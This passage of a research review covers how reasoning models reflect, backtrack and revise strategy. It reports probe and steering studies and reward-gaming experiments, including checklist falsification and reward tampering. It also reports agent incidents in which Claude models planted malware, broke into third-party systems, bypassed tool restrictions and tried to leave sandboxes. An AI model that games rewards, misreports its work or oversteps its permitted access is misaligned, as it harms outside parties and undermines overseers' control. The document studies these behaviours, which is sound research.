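Zhao and colleagues also deleted many steps at once and had the model answer from the rest. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. The low-scoring steps were therefore mostly dispensable even as a group. However, this test starts from a finished chain of thought, so a step expressing doubt can be deleted without harm even if it led the model to the right method, because later steps already contain that method.

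### Reading correctness from activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as whether a model's current answer is right, from the model's activations. Researchers train it on activations recorded at many points where they already know the correct prediction. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", so that each piece contained one candidate answer. Another model marked each answer right or wrong. A probe then had to predict this mark from the reasoning model's activations at the end of each piece.

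A probe's accuracy is measured here as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on R1's reasoning, the result was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a larger Qwen model, it exceeded 0.9 on the AIME, though that test had only about a hundred candidate answers.

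Any probe that scores above 0.5 has some cut-off at which it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. That is the condition a + b < 1, under which checking and independent retries raise accuracy. So these models contain the information that a useful checker needs, but they don't necessarily act on it. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the Llama model at the first answer the probe rated at least 90% likely to be right, it used 19% fewer tokens and kept its accuracy of 88.6%. With a threshold of 85%, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Evidently, much of the checking that the model normally did after those answers was redundant.

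Using the probe to decide when to stop gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a set number of answers at similar token use. Some later reflection therefore helps, and the activations indicate fairly well when it is still needed.

The probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and peaked at 79%. But about 77% of this model's candidate answers on MATH were right, so a classifier that always predicted "right" would nearly match that peak. The score of 0.84 is better evidence that the signal exists, because it doesn't depend on how common right answers are.

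A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training on long reasoning, did much worse. Learning to write long chains of thought may therefore improve a model's internal representation of whether its answers are right. But a reasoning model has also written more checks by the time it finishes, and the probe may be detecting their results.

### Easy recall and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict which answer a model would finally choose, whether right or wrong. They ran R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly needs recall, and GPQA Diamond, a harder one. A probe that used a single token's activations did barely better than chance, so they used one that combines activations from the whole text so far. Its accuracy, averaged over all points in R1's reasoning, was 88% on MMLU and 68% on GPQA.

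Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with a second language model that read the chain of thought and inferred which answer the reasoning model was heading for. On MMLU, the probe was accurate from the beginning, and the second model caught up only later. On GPQA, both started near chance and improved together. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which the second model's accuracy rose from the rate for the probe. For R1, the size of the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's reasoning looked partly performative even on the hard GPQA questions.

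The reader was told to give no prediction rather than guess too early, which may exaggerate the gap. But some of the reasoning was clearly for show. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted R1's final choice with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, and that confidence didn't change.

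Reasoning that is performative in R1 may be necessary in a smaller model answering the same question. On MMLU, the probe could barely predict the final choice of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning at first, and the probe's accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the text. R1 also writes unnecessary text on hard questions. Stopping it on GPQA when the probe reached 80% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy and saved half of the tokens.

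### Written and internal changes of mind

If reflection is genuine, a model should express doubt mostly when its internal answer is unsettled. Boppana and colleagues report that this is almost always so, but their counts show a weaker pattern. In responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, R1 expressed a change of mind in about 20 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in its other responses. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 53 and 96.

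Written doubt is about twice as common when the probe detects uncertainty inside the model, which would be surprising if the doubt were pure imitation. But a fair amount of written doubt also appears when the probe detects no uncertainty, and those passages may well be performative reflection.

In some cases, the written and internal changes come at about the same time. In one example, R1 had to give the output of a print command in Python 3. It first favored the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

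Boppana and colleagues looked for this pattern across all responses by comparing expressed changes of mind with jumps of at least 20% in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump as in other stretches of ten steps, but there was no such relationship on GPQA. The results for GPT-OSS were mixed, and changing the window or threshold changed the trends substantially. The timing therefore doesn't show whether written reconsideration causes internal changes or describes them afterwards.

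A network can change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that reasons by repeating computations in its activations instead of producing text. On 32% of questions, one answer led for at least three steps, then another led for at least three and became the final choice. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, so the model seems to have rejected a superficial match. It was also 34% more accurate on questions where it reversed, although those questions may have differed in other ways.

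### From reading activations to changing them

A probe can find an answer that the network isn't using. The activations might encode several candidates, or the probe might learn to work out the answer from other information. Boppana and colleagues partly ruled this out by training a probe on random labels and finding that it did no better than chance. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that a signal of the final answer is easy to confuse with a signal of what the model is about to write. It treats whether an answer can be read as a separate question from whether the signal affects behaviour.

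Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. A direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. To get a direction for backtracking, for example, they can average the activations from just before the model backtracks, then subtract the average of its activations on ordinary text. If adding this direction makes the model backtrack more, the direction has a causal effect on backtracking.

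*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a probe to predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model wrote any reasoning, then steered the activations along the probe's direction. Steering often changed the answer, and the model sometimes introduced false premises that supported the new one. The steering may only have made certain answer tokens more likely at the end, so the researchers don't conclude that it changed an early decision.

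In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict this choice with high confidence, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often gave reasons for the new choice rather than against it. Written deliberation about an action can therefore be a rationalisation. Where steering reversed only 7% of choices, however, the early signal had little effect on the model's action.

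Steering can also make a model use a check that it would otherwise ignore. Zhao and colleagues corrupted earlier reasoning steps and selected cases in which the model's later check was correct but its answer was still wrong. They then steered the check's activations along the average difference between high- and low-scoring steps. At the best layer, this corrected about 51% of the answers. The check's wording stayed the same, so whether a check works depends partly on how the network processes it.

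Comparisons with random directions show that some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. In 55% of cases on AMC problems, the chosen direction made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model follow a corrupted step that it had been ignoring, while a random direction did so in 4%. On the AIME, the chosen direction made a small Nemotron model ignore a corrupted step in 91% of cases, but a random direction did so in 77%, so almost any disturbance seems to have been enough.

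### A direction that existed before the training

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) used steering to investigate where backtracking comes from. They ran both the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on R1's reasoning on the same chains of thought. They then computed a backtracking direction from each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking.

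The direction from the base model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model evidently already represented something relevant, perhaps that a line of reasoning was going badly, and the later training connected it to backtracking.

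The direction doesn't directly make the word "wait" more probable, so it seems to represent something more abstract. It is also only part of the mechanism, because it is often active when the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes inactive when it does. Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model and measured backtracking by counting words. Their results show how the habit arises, but not whether the extra backtracking improved any answers.

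Reflection may also be hard to isolate inside a network. *Reflection Steering* (2026) reports that a direction computed from reflective and non-reflective passages is mixed with general reasoning, so steering against it can remove useful information. If a model does worse after such steering, the loss of reflection might not be the cause.

### Learning when to use a skill

Base models already produce some reflective text, so reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to reflect. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids of a base model and the reasoning model trained from it.

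First, they sorted each reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 categories according to its activations, without choosing the categories beforehand. For each category, they trained a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and a program steers the base model in that category's direction, though the base model still chooses the token.

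The share of the performance gap that the hybrid recovers is

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH-500, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1%, the model trained from it by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%, and their hybrid scored 81.8%. The hybrid closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or about 60%. Across four such pairs and three maths tests, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap, with steering applied to only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained on R1's reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues report that an average of 11% of the gap was closed, although the figures for all three tests in their table average about 8%.

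In the two pairs where this was tested, picking categories at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the directions with random ones made the hybrid perform worse than the base model alone.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones. Ward and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Their reasoning model had learned from R1's examples, and steering couldn't make its base model backtrack, so the training must have added something, even though it built on a direction the base model already had. Venhoff and colleagues recovered almost none of the gap between the same two models, but they acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding the right directions for models trained by imitation.

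The share of the gap recovered also differed between small and large models. On the two harder tests, the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning recovered only 49% to 60%, compared with the 76% average. The rest of the gap could come from new skills or from differences that a handful of categories can't capture. The tests also stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the long searches that reasoning models carry out on the hardest problems.

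The result supports a mixture of the two theoretical views. The ability to judge when to change the kind of reasoning is a directly trained competence, stored in the reasoning model's weights. But the hybrid improved by writing different text, which suggests that the steps helped it reach the answer. The categories cover all kinds of reasoning, including plain calculation, and the experiments that removed parts of the method didn't test checking or backtracking separately, so reflection could account for a large or small share of the recovered gap.

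## Agents that change strategy when blocked

When a model works on a maths problem, its own mistakes are almost the only obstacle. An agent, a model that acts through software tools and sees the results, also runs into missing files, refused permissions and machines that don't respond. If it then finds another way to reach the same goal, it begins to resemble Yudkowsky's second blender and to do the kind of planning that Gillen and Barnett think unpredictable obstacles require.

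OpenAI (2024) described an early case in the o1 system card, its safety report on the model. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to obtain a secret string, the flag, from a target computer, but the target had failed to start because of a configuration error. The model discovered that it could control the software running the exercise, and briefly tried to work out what was wrong. When it couldn't repair the target, it started a new copy in a way that revealed the flag. OpenAI considered this benign and typical of system administration, but also saw elements of power seeking, because the model had responded to an impossible task by gaining access to more resources and using them to reach its goal.

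When the repair failed, the model kept its goal and changed its method, which is strategy revision. But starting a fresh copy of something that won't run is also one of the first things an administrator would try, so the model could have learned the whole sequence in training. Telling these explanations apart would take many runs with different faults, including some unlike anything in the training data, and a version of the model that had to act without writing its reasoning first.

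### Reflecting on a low score

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, ran a more controlled test. They studied specification gaming, in which a model earns its reward by meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose. They adapted five tasks from an earlier study in which Anthropic researchers examined how mild gaming can develop into something worse:

- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a philosophical question after reading the user's opinions, and earns reward for agreeing with them.
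- **Flattery:** the model rates the user's bad poems, and has to give them at least 3 out of 5.
- **Checklist (two versions):** the model reports whether everything on a list is done before an expensive training run. Some of its own items aren't done, but it earns 1 for reporting that the list is complete and −1 otherwise. In one version, a comment on the list warns that the user will double-check.
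- **Reward tampering:** the user asks how many training episodes have taken place. No file contains the number, but the model can edit the program that calculates its reward.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. In the baseline condition, a model made a single attempt. In the reflection condition, it was shown its reward after each attempt, and if the reward was too low, it was prompted to reflect on how to do better. It then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context and its weights unchanged.

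On the checklist without the warning, GPT-4o-mini never gamed the task in 10,240 single attempts. GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of 1,024 attempts, and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. With reflection, GPT-4o-mini gamed the task in 2% of its series of attempts, and the other models did so in up to 97%. The more capable models needed fewer rounds to find the strategy.

Having several attempts doesn't explain the difference. At o1-mini's rate of 1.1% per attempt, ten independent attempts would include at least one success only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.989^10). Letting the models reason before acting wasn't enough either, since they also had a private space to think in the single attempts.

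This is the most direct evidence so far that reflection can lead a model to a strategy it would otherwise almost never try. But McKee-Reid and colleagues did not test models that saw their low reward and tried again without writing a reflection, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the score and how much from the reflection. On the checklist task, a model that has just earned −1 for reporting "incomplete" needs little or no reflection to try the opposite.

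Reflection didn't always lead to scheming. The models sometimes tried to finish the missing checklist items themselves, although the instructions said it was too late. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models tested on every task, never tampered with their reward program in these series.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts, one task after another, and tested it on single attempts without reflection. The model tampered with its reward program in two of three training runs, though very rarely, when the successes came from series of attempts with reflection, and never when they came from single attempts. However, two of the three single-attempt runs stopped early because they produced too few successes, so the comparison depends largely on one full run.

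Reflection and training both contributed to tampering in the runs where it appeared. Reflection helped the model find the strategies, and training stored what the model learned from them.

Newer models game tasks too. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) looked for gaming in test runs by checking unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. In one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found the same two cases, the language model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. METR concludes that it may have missed a lot of gaming. Even a complete count wouldn't show whether the models had found these strategies by reflecting.

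### Four break-ins

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four capture-the-flag exercises in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They reasoned in writing between actions and worked for 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 decided early on to plant harmful software in a public repository, where it expected the exercise's fictional target to pick it up. It needed an account to do this, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for a number, then for money to pay for one. When that failed, it got an email address another way. It published the software about 1,300 actions after choosing the plan, and went on to enter a real company's database.

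This search resembles the hunt for GPUs that Gillen imagined. It doesn't settle his disagreement with mattmacdermott about whether an AI would think of such tactics, because the exercise called for breaking into computers.

The other three models turned to outside systems after they lost their assigned targets or attacked them without success. An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, but between those attempts it kept going and broke into a system belonging to an uninvolved third party.

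The next month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, some on US government websites, which Anthropic considers much less severe and minimal in impact. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it bypassed limits on its browsing tool or accessed data that normally required a fee. These cases show that Claude's workarounds aren't confined to those four exercises, but we can't tell from a successful workaround how the model came to choose it.

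### What the written reasoning changed

To find out what had driven the break-ins, Anthropic reran the models from points in the transcripts after changing what they had read or written. In one test, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, with earlier results edited to look more clearly like the real internet. The model wrote that its surroundings might be real in about 88% of these reruns, up from about 11% without the edits. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, as before.

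By this measure, the model's deliberation about whether the internet was real was largely performative, since its actions stayed the same when its stated view changed. Another possibility is that the model was willing to act while in doubt and gave up a plan only when it was certain. When an added line stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, and in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

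Written reasoning had a clearer effect on the research model. In the original transcript, this model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When the researchers began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. When they began with a statement that the internet was simulated, it never stopped, and with a neutral opening it stopped in 14% of reruns. So a sentence in the chain of thought can determine what an agent does, but the researchers supplied that sentence here, and the model seldom concluded by itself that the situation was real.

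Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but questions about whether it had permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. Forbidding access reduced how often it acted against the company, from about 69% of unedited reruns to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access and to none when the instructions forbade it. The model could take permission into account but rarely raised the issue unprompted. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in R1 and QwQ, which rarely corrected wrong answers unless prompted.

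Anthropic suspects that the models carried on partly because they had already started. It tested this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped in the reruns. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did.

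This "momentum effect" is better explained by a habit of persisting than by the model weighing its options again at each step. But an instruction may have less effect whenever more text follows it, whatever that text contains. Replacing the model's own actions with unrelated text of the same length would show how much those actions contributed.

The earlier text also seems to have affected how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence. Separate copies of the model that saw each result by itself judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model clearly identified such signs at only 1% of its actions. In Guo and colleagues' rebus puzzles, models gave up wrong answers much more readily once their earlier reasoning was gone. In both cases the earlier text probably influenced what the model did next, mostly by keeping it on its original course.

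One result is evidence against the idea that the research model persisted purely out of habit. Anthropic reran the model with an added instruction that it could end the exercise, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of its target disappearing, so its persistence depended on what else it could do. It may have compared its options, or it may just have followed the new instruction. Varying the penalty for quitting would help to tell these apart, because a planner should accept a small penalty and refuse a large one when there is still a good chance of success.

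### Persistence and gaming learned in training

If persistence is partly a habit, training should be able to weaken it. Anthropic has developed training tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. In some, the researchers make an ordinary task impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. They continued training a half-finished Mythos 5 in two ways and scored all three versions from 1 to 10 on how far they argued their way around prohibitions or inconvenient evidence. The half-finished model averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained on more of the boundary tasks averaged 2.8.

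It is less clear that ordinary reinforcement learning caused the problem. Flaws in some of Mythos 5's computer-use tasks made the intended solution unavailable, and the model sometimes responded by making up data or bypassing warnings, reasoning that the setting was only a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes and became rarer as training went on. If the reward had consistently encouraged the behavior, it should have become more common.

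However, flawed rewards can teach a model to game them. In an Anthropic study from November 2025, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, researchers gave a base model hints about how to game its reward and then trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to game the tasks, and at exactly that point it also started to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging research.

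The September assessment includes a similar result for a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage gaming. In an exercise with no honest solution, this version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The test measured willingness rather than the ability to invent a plan, because the researchers had kept the necessary steps simple and the model could find notes from other agents explaining what to do.

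Both studies support the idea that direct training is one source of the tendency to game. They would be more informative about reflection if the researchers had also compared the trained models with and without written reasoning on obstacles that required a new plan.

A model might also look for a way around an obstacle partly by imitation, because it has read that models like it do so. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discuss Claude's tendency to game rewards but contain no examples of it. Such training could make a model game its rewards either more or less often.

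### Repeating a blocked plan or finding another

Anthropic also built two simulated tests around obstacles. In the first, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lies outside the permitted systems. In the second, the agent can't finish a software or data task without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each Claude model took a severely harmful action in the first test or tried to leave the sandbox in the second. The capture-the-flag rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor runs that simulation and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

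| Model | Harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in both tests, though by these figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. If the models differed mainly in a general drive to get past obstacles, the same models would rank near the top of both.

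That looks more like separate habits for separate settings than one general procedure, which is what mattmacdermott would expect. The evidence is weak because it covers only eight models and the tests count different kinds of action. Developers may also have trained a model to respect boundaries in one setting but not in the other.

Neither test shows what an agent does after a plan fails. Anthropic came closer to testing this when it replayed three of the incidents with a program that denies dangerous actions and gives the agent a reason. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the program also denied. Opus 4.7 generally dropped the attack and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely tried to continue an attack after a denial, though the program denied only 7% of its actions.

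Mythos 5 responded much like the small multiplication models in Yu, Xia and colleagues' study, which got stuck at one position and repeated the same error. A good planner would notice that the whole approach had failed and try a different one. But Anthropic made only a limited number of these reruns, and each began mid-attack, when the model might already have been strongly inclined to continue.

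The models were more flexible in other reruns. When Anthropic gave the research model only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the systems it had found and always began looking for simulated targets that might be valid. Mythos 5 similarly looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of reruns. In these cases, the models gave up a plan for a good reason and looked for another way to reach the same goal, which is the best evidence in the assessment that they were choosing actions for their results.

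None of these reruns removed the chain of thought, so it is still unclear whether the agents needed written reflection to change strategy. A proper test would have an agent face the same obstacles, familiar and unfamiliar, with and without its chain of thought.

Persistence of this kind also doesn't show that a model has a goal beyond its current task, a gap that *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out. Anthropic found no sign in the incidents of any aim except completing the exercise. One possible broader aim is what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents whatever is grading it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

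The research model may have quit readily because it had no lasting attachment to finding flags, or because it cared about its grade in every task and the offer promised no penalty for quitting. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making the same offer in many different tasks, with and without the promise.

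## Whether longer reasoning makes a model's aims more consistent

Some theorists expect that reflection can unify an AI's goals. If so, models that reason for longer should behave more consistently. There is less reason to expect this of current models than of the future AIs these theorists have in mind, because current models don't normally retain their conclusions from one chain of thought to the next. Reflection therefore makes a model's separate attempts agree only if it leads to the same conclusion each time.

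### The same mistake or a different one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models answer the same questions many times. They split a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same in every attempt, and variance, the part that changes. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

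Both terms are sums over all the questions. The paper mainly uses a version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared distances gave similar results and are easier to work through.

Suppose two hypothetical models, Steady and Scattered, repeatedly take a test with four options per question. Steady always gets the same half of the questions right and picks the same wrong option each time on each of the others. Scattered has a 50% chance of picking the right option on any question, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If we write an answer as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, the squared distance from the correct list is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Both models therefore have an average squared error of 1.

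Steady's answers never vary, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Scattered's answers to a question average 1/2 for the right option and 1/6 for each of the three wrong options. Its bias term is the squared distance between that average and the correct answer, (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3. The remaining 2/3 of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 0.67.

Suppose Scattered improves until it picks the right option 90% of the time, with its errors still spread evenly. Two of its attempts at the same question will agree 81% of the time, up from 33%, but its error-incoherence will rise to 0.93. The measure describes the errors a model still makes, so it can rise while the model's behaviour becomes more consistent.

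### Natural length and set length

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tests included GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix real software problems, and the researchers recorded which of the software's tests its code passed. They also asked the models about their own attitudes, for example to being disconnected.

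Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning on average and on coding tasks that took more actions. More mistakes don't automatically raise the measure, though one online commenter thought the finding was trivially true because models make more mistakes on harder questions. If Scattered's accuracy fell from 90% back to 50%, its error-incoherence would fall too. The finding means that models repeated their mistakes less consistently on questions with long reasoning. Difficulty could still explain this, because a model may have a fixed misconception about an easy question but guess at a hard one.

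Hägele and colleagues held the question constant by dividing the attempts at each one into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. However, indecision could cause both the length and the incoherence, since a model undecided between options may write more and then settle on any of them. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that fewer of the options have short plausible arguments than long ones. The pattern would then come from the questions and would not be evidence about the models.

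Researchers can avoid the problem of indecision by setting the amount of reasoning themselves. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets on GPQA, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Where both errors and this share fell, the models' answers had almost certainly become more consistent.

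A model's errors tend to be less consistent when it happens to reason for longer, but they seem to become slightly more consistent when researchers increase its reasoning budget. The budget experiment is better evidence of how longer reasoning affects consistency, although the effect was small and the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger reasoning budgets help through better backtracking and error correction, but their one attempt to check this was inconclusive. They counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to its length. On GPQA, this had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, questions with more "Wait"s had higher error-incoherence. This comparison is between different questions, so difficulty may again be responsible.

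### Averaged answers and larger models

Averaging separate attempts reduced error-incoherence more reliably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging four of Scattered's answers would cut its variance from 2/3 to 1/6 and its error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.33. A model that solves a problem several ways within one chain of thought might get a similar benefit, but its later solutions can repeat mistakes from the earlier ones. Agents often can't use averaging because they can't undo their actions.

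The results on model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Accuracy improved with size throughout.

In a more artificial test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. These networks wrote no reasoning, so any consistency in their target came directly from training.

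The paper also includes a survey from a blog post by one of its co-authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. The survey shows how people use the two words, but it provides very little evidence about how reasoning affects a model.

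### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent goals

*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it made hardly any errors. RobertM sees no reason why such a model couldn't coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests.

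One of the paper's authors, replying to RobertM's essay, thinks this would still be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would vary between copies and over time. That follows only if the errors come from pursuing goals. A chess player who always wants to win may lose in a different way each time, and a model's errors on GPQA could easily vary in the same way.

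RobertM also argues that a deceptive model could look friendly while people were measuring it. The author answers that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would count as bias. However, a test would detect this bias only if the model brought about that outcome during the test. Another commenter points out that varied behaviour can serve a fixed goal. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who wants to win against a skilled opponent should choose at random.

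The best argument for a connection comes from a commenter who defends the paper. The commenter argues that if AIs' abilities carry over to new situations better than their intended goals do, a capable AI that fails will usually do so by competently and consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Scattered failures would be evidence against that view. The reasoning is sound, but science questions are a poor place to apply it, because a model with almost any goal would have the same reasons to answer them correctly.

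In another reply, the authors suggest "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and Hägele and colleagues have revised their online summary to say "error incoherence". The measure also leaves out a lot of consistent behaviour. A question the model always gets right adds nothing to it, even if the model reaches the answer by a different route each time. Reaching the same result by different routes is roughly the kind of consistency that Yudkowsky's blender test is meant to detect.

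The questions about a model's own attitudes come closest to measuring goals. On these too, error-incoherence tended to rise with the length of reasoning. In one example, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every attempt. Its reasoning evidently wasn't leading it to a settled view. But reasoning length again varied naturally, and a model's answers about shutdown may not match what it would do.

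### Preferences without written reasoning

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the consistency of preferences instead of errors. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which the model preferred. They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would predict the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted chance of choosing x over y is

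P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The more accurately one set of utilities predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

Larger models' choices fitted the formula better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices produced one in under 1%.

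The prompt told the models to respond with only "A" or "B", and the models listed, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were ordinary chat models, so this consistency appeared without any written reflection. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more similar as the models got larger, and suggest that overlap in their training text caused this. On this evidence, consistent preferences more likely come from directly trained competence or imitation than from reflection.

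The models also seemed to value some things as means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation makes a good or bad result more likely. Larger models' preferences between starting situations matched how good their likely results were. The match disappeared when the researchers assumed unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Models may therefore have learned what usually leads to what, and use that knowledge to evaluate situations without writing out a forecast.

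Models don't always act on such preferences. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

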